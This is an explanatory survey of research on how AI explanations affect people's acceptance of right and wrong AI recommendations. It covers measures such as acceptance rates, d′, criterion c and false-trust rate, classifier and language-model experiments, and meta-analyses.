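# AI explanations that raise acceptance of recommendations whether or not they are correct

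## AI advice, explanations and how their effect is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer and a person makes the final choice. A dermatologist looks at a photograph of a mole, sees that a program has classified it as malignant, and decides whether to order a biopsy. A student reads a chatbot's solution to a physics problem and decides whether to copy it. The person makes the final choice because the AI makes mistakes and, in fields such as medicine or criminal justice, also because someone must be accountable for the outcome. This protects against the AI's mistakes only to the extent that the person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

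Designers often add an explanation to an AI's recommendation, meaning anything presented as the reason for it. They hope the explanation will help people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In several experiments, however, people who saw an explanation accepted more of the AI's recommendations, including more of the wrong ones. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong advice overreliance. Other experiments found no such effect, and a few found that explanations helped people catch errors. Comparing these results requires knowing what each experiment measured, because the same behavior can count as a success on one measure and a failure on another.

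### Types of explanation

The older explanations in this literature accompany classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as genuine and fake hotel reviews. The newer ones come from language models, which write reasons in prose.

| Type | What the person sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | The AI labels a hotel review as fake, and color marks the words that weighed most toward that label. |
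| Similar examples | The AI labels a plate of food as high in fat, and four photographs show plates that it puts in the same class. |
| List of recognized features | The AI labels a slice of cake as high in fat, and a list names cream cheese and nuts as its main nutrients. |
| Written rationale | A chatbot answers a physics problem and adds a paragraph arguing that the answer is correct. |
| Reasoning trace | The chatbot's answer comes with the full text that the model generated before it. |
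| Reasoning summary | A few lines condense that text. |
| Two-sided explanation | One argument supports the chatbot's answer and another speaks against it. |

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared the last four types and noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users summaries instead of full traces. A written rationale is usually a post-hoc explanation, which the model produces after the answer and which need not reflect how the model reached it. An explanation is called faithful if it correctly reports what led the model to its answer. Faithfulness is separate from usefulness to the person who decides, since an argument that played no part in producing an answer may still expose a mistake in it.

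### Trust ratings and agreement rates

Asking people how much they trust the AI is the easiest way to evaluate an explanation, but it can mislead. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used a simulated AI that judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. Each classification came with an explanation, which was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of ingredients.

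In one experiment, 183 participants predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision people would face in practice. In a second experiment, 102 participants judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with the help of recommendations and explanations. People who predicted the AI's output trusted the AI that showed similar plates more (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), but people who judged the meals trusted the AI that listed ingredients more (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% of them preferred it. Yet when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, against 63% with similar plates. When the AI was right, accuracy hardly differed (81% and 78%).

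Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People have to study the explanation to predict an AI's output, but when judging a meal they can skip it and take the advice. A small follow-up fits this reading. Eleven people judged meals while thinking aloud, which forces some attention to the explanation, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. These were small samples of people looking at pictures of food, though the team repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. The explanations were of some use, since people who saw either kind answered correctly 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations. But the trust ratings were not a reliable guide to which kind of explanation was better.

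One might instead count how often people agree with the AI. This records behavior, but it doesn't separate agreement with correct recommendations from agreement with incorrect ones. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. An AI makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, of which seven are right, and a person follows seven of the ten, for an agreement rate of 70%. If the person follows the seven right ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person follows all three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four decisions are correct. Someone who chose which seven to follow at random would expect 58% accuracy.

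Final accuracy is a better measure, but it still leaves out a lot. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with the same AI. With the first, people go from following 50% of the recommendations to following 30%, rejecting every wrong one but also more than half of the right ones. With the second, they follow 90%, including every wrong one. A designer who looked only at accuracy would rate the two explanations equally.

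Near-blind agreement also appears in real data. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, whose data Schoeffer and colleagues replotted, people given one type of explanation followed about 86% of the recommendations of an AI that was right about 67% of the time. Their decisions were 61.5% accurate. Following the same share of recommendations at random would have given an accuracy between 62% and 63%, and following all of them would have given 67%.

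In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on the AI in the right cases. They excluded several others that reported only accuracy, agreement, or how often people switched to the AI's answer. The 22 experiments did not share a settled set of measures. Overreliance was reported in 13, and the opposite, rejecting correct advice, in only 8.

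### Accuracy from two acceptance rates

The remedy is to split agreement in two. Let *p* be the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, *R* the share of right recommendations that people accept, and *W* the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. In a task with two options, final accuracy is

accuracy = *pR* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *W*)

The first term counts right advice that people follow. The second counts wrong advice that they reject, and with two options, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. If an explanation changes *R* by Δ*R* and *W* by Δ*W*, the gain in accuracy is

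gain = *p*Δ*R* − (1 − *p*)Δ*W*

In an invented example, people accept 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice without an explanation, and 80% and 60% with one. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the explanation raises people's accuracy from 66% to 72%. If the AI is right 40% of the time, it lowers their accuracy from 58% to 56%. People behave the same way in both cases, so whether the explanation helps or harms depends entirely on how often the AI is right. The break-even point is *p* = Δ*W* / (Δ*R* + Δ*W*), where *p* is the share of the AI's advice that is right, and Δ*R* and Δ*W* are the increases in acceptance of right and wrong advice. Here it is 50%.

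An accuracy gain from one experiment is therefore weak evidence about an AI with a different error rate, but readers can at least try *R* and *W* with another *p*. In the meal experiment, where the AI was right 75% of the time, the formula gives an overall accuracy of about 74% for the similar plates and 73% for the ingredient lists. If the AI had been right half of the time, the same acceptance rates would give about 71% and 65%. This assumes that people would treat the worse AI the same way, and they may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on highly reliable systems and too little on less reliable ones.

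### Discrimination and readiness to accept

In the invented example, both acceptance rates rose by ten points. This suggests that people became more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on noisy evidence, gives a separate measure for each. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying the theory to people who must detect faulty AI outputs.

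The theory assumes that each recommendation leaves the person with some impression of how plausible it is. Right recommendations seem more plausible on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The person accepts whatever exceeds some threshold. Two things then determine the acceptance rates, namely how far apart the two sets lie and where the person puts the threshold. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas, which in the present notation are

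*d*′ = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*W*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*R*) + *z*(*W*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The first measure, *d*′, measures discrimination. It is zero when people accept right and wrong advice equally often and grows as the two rates move apart. The second, *c*, measures a person's general tendency to accept or reject advice. It is negative for people who tend to accept, positive for those who tend to reject, and zero for those who lean neither way.

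In the invented example, *d*′ rises from 0.52 to 0.59 and *c* falls from −0.26 to −0.55, which means that discrimination barely changes while readiness to accept recommendations increases considerably.

Percent correct cannot separate how good people's memories are from how readily they say yes. Wixted compares two people in a memory test with equal numbers of familiar and new faces. One recognizes 84% of the familiar faces but also says yes to 16% of the new ones, for a score of 84%. The other says yes to 98% of the familiar faces and 50% of the new ones, for a score of 74%. Both have a *d*′ of 2, so their memories are equally good, but the second person says yes more readily.

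*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows that accepting more AI advice raises accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can lower it when the person is more accurate. In one of the paper's datasets, people trying to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time unaided, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have been much more accurate if they had accepted more advice, even without getting better at judging it. However, an overseer whose job is to catch the AI's errors needs to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

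The simple formulas for the two measures assume that the impressions from right and wrong advice follow normal curves of equal width, but real data often don't fit this assumption. Neither measure can be calculated when someone accepts all or none of one kind of advice, because *z* has no value at 0% or 100%. Researchers then adjust the rate slightly, and Wixted recommends designing the task so that such rates are rare. An experiment must also include both right and wrong recommendations, because a person who accepts 25 correct recommendations in a row may be an excellent judge or may accept everything.

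The rates also depend on which cases are counted. In some experiments, people see the recommendation together with the task, and every final decision that matches the advice counts as acceptance, even if the person would have given the same answer unaided. In others, people answer first, then see the advice and may revise their answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this second design. It also lets researchers measure how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it.

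Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments and looked only at cases where the person's own answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These averages give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about +0.63. The positive *c* means that people were rather reluctant to take advice, and on this basis the typical error is to ignore an AI that is right. The team also computed both measures for 16 conditions with added explanations and found no clear overall pattern in either.

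### The false-trust rate

*R* and *W* start from the advice and ask what people do with it. Someone who receives the finished decisions, such as the head of a clinic, may want to start from the other end: of the recommendations that people accepted, how many were wrong? Palod and colleagues call this share false trust. In the notation used above it is

false-trust rate = (1 − *p*)*W* / [*pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*]

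The rate depends on *p* as well as on the person. In the invented example, the rate without an explanation is 15% if the AI is right 80% of the time and 52% if it is right 40% of the time, even though people's judgment is the same in both cases. The table shows the example's results on all the measures so far.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice, *R* | 70% | 80% |
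| Acceptance of wrong advice, *W* | 50% | 60% |
| Accuracy, AI right 80% of the time | 66% | 72% |
| Accuracy, AI right 40% of the time | 58% | 56% |
| Discrimination, *d*′ | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Readiness to accept, *c* | −0.26 | −0.55 |
| False-trust rate, AI right 80% of the time | 15% | 16% |
| False-trust rate, AI right 40% of the time | 52% | 53% |

For a given AI, the false-trust rate rises and falls with the ratio of *W* to *R*. It can therefore fall while people accept more wrong answers, as long as acceptance of right answers grows faster. This happened in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, where the AI was right exactly half of the time. One-sided rationales raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 58% and of right answers from 60% to 74%, so the false-trust rate fell from 47% to 44%. Participants who saw the bare answer had the highest false-trust rate of any group, although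 they accepted comparatively few answers. Both acceptance rates are needed to tell whether an explanation that "reduced false trust" helped people spot errors.

### Tasks with more than two options

The accuracy formula relies on there being only two options. With four options, a person who rightly rejects the AI's answer must still choose among the other three. If the person then chooses correctly in a share *q* of these cases, accuracy becomes *pR* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *W*)*q*.

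With four options, rejecting wrong advice is worth less, which can turn a loss in accuracy into a gain. Suppose the people in the invented example pick blindly among the remaining three answers, so that *q* is one third, and the AI is right 40% of the time. The explanation then raises accuracy from 38% to 40%, whereas with two options and the same AI and acceptance rates, it lowered accuracy by two points. Acceptance of wrong advice rose by ten points in both cases, but people who have no better answer of their own lose little by accepting a wrong one. For open questions, which have unlimited possible answers, *q* depends mostly on whether the person could have solved the problem alone.

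Some experimenters avoid this difficulty by asking participants only whether the AI's answer is correct. That judgment always has two options, even when the underlying problem has more, so the simple formula applies. The result measures how well people check answers, but not how well they would have done at the task.

### Losses from reliance and losses from discrimination

If people with AI advice fall short of what they could achieve, they may be accepting advice too often, or too seldom, or in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, devised a way to divide the shortfall between these causes. They consider the cases in which the person's own first answer differs from the AI's, and they define the reliance level as the share of those cases in which the final decision is the AI's answer. (They speak of overreliance when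 this level is higher than it should be, a different usage from the one that refers to accepting a particular piece of wrong advice.)

Their benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who draws the best possible conclusion from the available information and picks whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right. The baseline is the score from always using the AI's answer or always using the person's, whichever does better. The maximum is the ideal decision-maker's score when choosing case by case. The difference between the two is the most that combining the person and the AI could add. An explanation does not raise the maximum, because it contains nothing that the ideal decision-maker could not already extract from the case and the recommendation. It can only help real people use information they already had.

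The key step is to add a third score, that of an ideal decision-maker who must accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the real people did but can choose in which cases. The reliance loss is the gap between the ceiling and this score, and it results from accepting too often or too seldom. The discrimination loss is the gap between this score and what people actually achieved, and it results from accepting in the wrong cases.

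Suppose the acceptance rates from the invented example apply to 100 disagreements on two-option questions, with the AI right in 60 and the person in 40, and the information is good enough to settle every case. The floor is 60 correct decisions and the ceiling is 100. Without an explanation, people accept 42 right and 20 wrong recommendations and make 62 correct decisions. An ideal decision-maker who also had to accept 62 recommendations would make 98 correct decisions, so the reliance loss is 2 decisions and the discrimination loss is 36. With the explanation, people accept 48 right and 24 wrong recommendations and make 64 correct decisions. An ideal decision-maker who had to accept 72 would make 88, so the reliance loss is 12 and the discrimination loss is 24.

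The discrimination loss falls by a third although *d*′ has barely changed, because the more often people accept advice, the less accuracy they can lose by accepting it in the wrong cases. A person who accepted everything would have a discrimination loss of zero without discriminating at all. A designer can use the loss to estimate how much accuracy better discrimination would recover at the current level of reliance, but *d*′ is the better guide to whether people can tell right advice from wrong.

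Guo and colleagues applied the framework to published experiments, including the one on hotel reviews, where the ceiling was barely higher than the floor. The AI was so much better than the participants that their own answers could add almost nothing, and no explanation could have made the combination much better than the AI alone. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether explanations help people and AI complement each other.

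Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used four-option questions from the law school admission test, on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to raise accuracy because people accepted too much advice. People did accept more than the ideal decision-maker would have, with and without explanations, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, so making participants more skeptical in general would have improved their performance by almost nothing. The size of this loss depends on how the best achievable performance is estimated. Because every long text is unique, the main estimate assumes the ideal decision-maker knows more than anyone could. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis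 with a deliberately cautious estimate.

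## Experiments with highlighted words and expert-written reasons

By 2021, several experiments had found that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed eight such results and found that, although the explanations may have helped people, the AI would have been more accurate alone in every case. On fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the AI's help raised people's accuracy from 46% to 74%, just short of the AI's own 75%.

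Bansal and colleagues looked instead for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. They chose an AI about as accurate as the people it advised, so that there was room for such an improvement.

### An AI about as accurate as its users

The researchers used three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews, of beers in one task and books in the other, was mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, they answered 20 four-option questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a test of logical reasoning that Cohen and colleagues also used in a later study. In pilot tests, unaided people were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. The AI, built on the language model RoBERTa, was right on 65% of the LSAT questions and 84% of the reviews, which the researchers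 had selected to produce that figure. It therefore gave eight wrong recommendations in each set of reviews and seven in the LSAT set.

The researchers recruited 1,626 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. After screening, most conditions had about 100 people. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Those who scored above 90% on the reviews earned a bonus, and they could not reach that score by accepting everything the AI recommended.

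Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. The baseline group saw nothing else. This is a demanding comparison, because a confidence score already gives people some idea of when the AI is likely to be wrong. Other groups also saw reasons for the AI's answer or for its two most likely answers. A further group saw adaptive explanations, which gave reasons for one answer when the AI was confident and for two when it was not.

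The explanations for the reviews were highlighted words, selected by LIME, a program that estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's output. In one extra condition, a researcher instead highlighted a convincing phrase by hand. The team found no program that could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so a researcher wrote up to two sentences supporting each answer. For correct answers, the researcher condensed the explanation in a test-preparation book, and for incorrect ones, the researcher wrote an argument in the same tone. Wrong recommendations on the LSAT questions therefore also came with a carefully written argument.

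The table gives average accuracies, mostly from a later compilation, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, which Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues published in 2022.

| Condition | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| Recommendation and confidence score | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
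| Same, with reasons for the AI's answer | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| Same, with reasons for two answers | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| Same, with adaptive explanations from LIME | 88% | 92% | – |
| Same, with adaptive explanations by a researcher | 89.5% | 91% | 70% |

People working with the AI were more accurate than both the AI alone and unaided participants in every condition on every task. However, none of the explanations improved accuracy statistically significantly more than showing the AI's confidence score. On the LSAT task, people and the AI were less closely matched in accuracy than planned, because unaided participants in the main study scored 58%, well below the pilot group.

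The overall scores combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better than the baseline group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. They were more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not these were correct. On the reviews, where the AI was right 84% of the time, acceptance of wrong advice would have to rise by more than five percentage points to cancel the gain from a one-point rise in acceptance of correct advice. Overreliance can therefore increase considerably while the overall score barely changes.

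### The exception on book reviews

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw reasons for its answer were 5% more accurate than the baseline group. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot. Most unaided people judged most of the misclassified book reviews correctly, so participants who kept seeing the AI fail on easy cases may have learned to rely on it less. In support of this, 30% of participants on the book reviews wrote afterwards that they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on the beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT questions. One participant gave up on the AI's advice after two incorrect answers. A participant on the beer reviews instead followed every recommendation after making several mistakes of their own.

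This could explain why the highlights failed to persuade people, but not why they helped, because the baseline group saw the same mistakes and got the same feedback. Perhaps the highlights made some of the mistakes more obvious. On the two review tasks, 17% of users reported using them to check the AI's decisions, compared with 2% on the LSAT, and one user became cautious after noticing that the AI sometimes focused on the wrong points. There were only eight misclassified book reviews, so the result may also be specific to those eight.

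### Adaptive and hand-made explanations

The idea for adaptive explanations came from a pilot study on beer reviews. Reasons for both answers seemed to make people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but reasons for a single answer worked better when the AI was right. Since AI systems tend to be less confident when they are wrong, Bansal and colleagues used the confidence score to switch between the two. They set the threshold at the median, about 89%, so that half the reviews came with highlights for both answers. Seven of the eight wrong recommendations were in this half.

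On these uncertain cases, people who saw reasons for both answers agreed with the AI less often than people who saw reasons for only one, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. One difficulty is that the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 uncertain reviews, so disagreeing more often across all of them would lose more correct answers than it gained. The AI's one other mistake came with high confidence and highlights for only one answer, and Bansal and colleagues think people may need a different kind of help to notice such errors.

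Explanations that people liked better did not solve the problem either. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found the hand-made adaptive highlights useful, compared with 38% for LIME's, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. As with the ingredient lists in the meal experiment, people's preferences were a poor guide to how well they decided.

The participants were crowd workers doing short tasks, and they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that this order makes independent judgment difficult and that experts with more at stake might behave differently.

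### Experiments that found no clear rise in acceptance

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) found no evidence that explanations make people follow an AI more often. They divided 300 crowd workers into six groups of 50. Three groups judged from short profiles whether a person had a high or low income, and three judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, one group worked without AI, one saw an AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. The rule listed a few facts about the person that were enough to produce the prediction, whatever the other facts were.

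On the income task, people were right 64% of the time on their own, 70% with the AI's prediction, and 73% with the prediction and the rule. On the reoffending task, the figures were 63.7%, 63.9% and 60%. The rule made no significant difference to accuracy on either task. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to judge its advice, but the rule did not measurably improve that ability. Of the 200 people who had an AI's help, only 14 were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those had seen no rule.

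The size of the study may partly explain why Alufaisan and colleagues' results differ from those of Bansal and colleagues. Alufaisan and colleagues chose group sizes to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a smaller rise in acceptance. The format of the explanation is a less convincing reason, because rules can also increase acceptance. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people chose insulin doses with an AI's help. When the recommendation came with a rule or with examples, participants followed it significantly more often, whether or not it was correct, but they were not significantly more accurate.

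Highlights do not always raise acceptance either. In an experiment by Carton and colleagues on identifying toxic online comments, highlighting words and passages affected neither people's accuracy nor how often they followed the AI. However, people seemed to miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. Carton and colleagues suspect that people concentrated on the highlighted text and paid less attention to the rest.

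### Predicted profits as explanations

An AI can also justify a recommendation by predicting the outcome of each choice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a pilot study where 121 people decided whether to lend to 12 applicants. The AI was right about eight of the applicants. One group saw only its recommendations, another also saw the predicted profit or loss for each choice, and a third saw how much weight the model gave to facts such as income and credit score.

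People followed 62.0% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no explanation, 62.5% when they saw the weights, and 70.9% when they saw predicted profits. The increase with predicted profits was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14), so it is at most a hint that they increase overreliance. People also followed more of the correct recommendations when they saw predicted profits (83.8%) than when they saw no explanation (about 80%, calculated from the reported accuracies). Overall accuracy was almost the same in these two groups (65.5% and 65.9%).

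On these averages, discrimination (*d*′) falls from about 0.53 to 0.43 and the criterion (*c*) falls from about −0.57 to −0.77. People accepted advice more readily and, if anything, became slightly worse at judging it. This would make sense, because the model recommends whichever choice has the higher predicted profit. The profit figure is therefore mostly the recommendation restated in dollars, and it gives people little to check the recommendation against.

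Most of the increase came from cases in which the AI predicted a loss. People followed 80.6% of these recommendations with the explanation and 70.7% without one (*p* = 0.08 for the difference across the three groups). Jakubik and colleagues had expected this, since people generally dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. If the pattern holds up in a larger study, the content of an explanation can affect acceptance by making people fear a loss, apart from how well it supports the recommendation.

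### Wrong reasons for right advice

Accepting a correct recommendation counts as a success on all the measures so far, even if the person accepts it for a bad reason. A bad reason can matter later, when the person has to do the task without the AI. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied this with 160 people who learned to tell apart three architectural styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian.

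Participants first classified six photographs of buildings by architectural style without help. They then classified twelve more, either unaided, with an AI's answer, with the answer and a correct explanation, or with the answer and an incorrect explanation. The AI's answer was always right. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the incorrect ones pointed to features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style. Participants could click a button to see a correct description of each style. Finally, everyone classified six new photographs without help and described the three styles in their own words. A language model graded the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders.

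| Group | Accuracy during the task | Accuracy afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer with incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

During the task, people shown incorrect explanations were significantly less accurate than people shown correct ones, but not significantly less accurate than people shown only the answer. Those shown incorrect explanations still accepted the great majority of the recommendations.

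Spitzer and colleagues call this later harm a misinformation effect, after the finding in psychology that false information can distort a person's memory of an event. Their strongest evidence comes from the written descriptions of the styles, where people who had seen incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than people who had seen only the answers. The evidence that people became worse at recognizing the styles is weaker. On the final photographs, the group with correct explanations scored 72.5% and the group with incorrect explanations scored 63.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.085). The group with incorrect explanations also did about as well as people given no explanations, and had improved by about 11 points since the start.

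### Pooled results

Because experiments have produced conflicting results, several researchers have combined them statistically. Schemmer and colleagues started from 393 articles and kept nine that reported accuracy on classification tasks in a comparable way. They expressed each result as a standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People who had an AI with explanations were considerably more accurate than people working alone (0.59). Their advantage over people who had only the AI's recommendations was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so the data do not show whether explanations help or harm accuracy on average.

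That second comparison rested on only 11 results and 999 observations. It left out the study by Bansal and colleagues because Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, so no group in that study qualified as receiving recommendations alone. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74, a range that includes both substantial harm and substantial benefit.

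Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI), repeated the meta-analysis with 27 articles. The comparison between explained and unexplained recommendations now covered 7,706 participants, and the pooled advantage of explanations was 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, as they do in many of these experiments, explanations add roughly one correct decision in a hundred.

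Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, considering, for example, whether it reported how people were assigned to groups. The advantage was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Haag also found no significant difference between the effects of explanations that show the weight of each feature, those that show similar examples, and those that show what would have changed the AI's answer.

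In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked whether people and AI perform better together than the better of the two does alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did better than the person alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (−0.23). Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to these features and more to the choice of task and how people and AI divide the work.

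Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), and when the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying bird photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This supports Bansal and colleagues' decision to avoid an AI that was much better than its users.

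The finding about explanations is less firm than one would expect from the number of experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and the two groups also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Explanations might help under some conditions and harm under others, but Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect this.

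One such condition may be feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 studies in that meta-analysis. When people received explanations and also learned whether their decisions had been correct, the person and AI together tended to outperform either alone. When people received explanations but no feedback, the pair tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. Feedback could plausibly teach people when to believe an explanation, but the studies with and without it also differed in other ways.

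The individual experiments only partly support this idea. Participants in the study by Bansal and colleagues received feedback and outperformed the AI, but those who saw only a confidence score did just as well, so explanations don't account for the result. Alufaisan and colleagues also gave participants feedback after every decision, but hardly any of them outperformed the AI.

All three meta-analyses pool overall performance, so an explanation that raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice, as happened with the beer reviews, can appear to have no effect in them. However, Berger and colleagues measured how well people told right advice from wrong separately from how readily they accepted advice, and found no clear pattern either.

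## Experiments with explanations written by language models

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, a researcher had to write the arguments for the law school admission questions by hand. Language models have since made such arguments easy to produce. If someone asks a model why a particular answer is correct, it will usually write a fluent paragraph supporting that answer, even when the answer is wrong.

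The words that LIME highlights depend at least partly on what the classifier did, but a written rationale has no such connection to the answer. If a model can argue equally well for both answers to a question, a good argument for one isn't evidence that the answer is right. Readers can learn only from differences between the two arguments, such as a statement they know to be false or a step that doesn't follow.

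*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of written explanations, with only 16 people per condition. Explanations led people to rely more on the model, including when it was wrong. Participants who saw explanations or retrieved passages were also overconfident. Their average confidence in their wrong judgments was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

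### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment. They gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw a response from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot. The researchers had prepared Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct.

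The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know this and got no feedback.

When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The increase for wrong answers could be due to chance. But when answers came with sources, an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by almost nine percentage points.

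The table also shows people's accuracy. The last column applies the accuracy formula to an AI that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would accept its right and wrong answers at the same rates.

| Shown with the answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
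| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The explanation alone raised accuracy by about three points, because agreement rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. At these acceptance rates, an explanation would improve accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 29% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the gain would be more than nine points. A developer could truthfully report that explanations make users more accurate, even though users also accept more of the AI's mistakes.

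People agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, so discrimination (*d*′) was negative. It was −0.33 without an explanation and −0.17 with one, a slight improvement but still worse than chance. People also accepted answers more readily with an explanation, as *c* fell from −0.61 to −0.86 (a lower *c* means greater readiness to accept).

This odd result comes from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues wanted questions that most people could not answer from memory, so they kept 12 that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. On such questions, the wrong answer seems more plausible to most people. Many participants who agreed with a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway, so an explanation could not increase agreement as much. The acceptance rates could be quite different on easier questions, or in a field that people know well.

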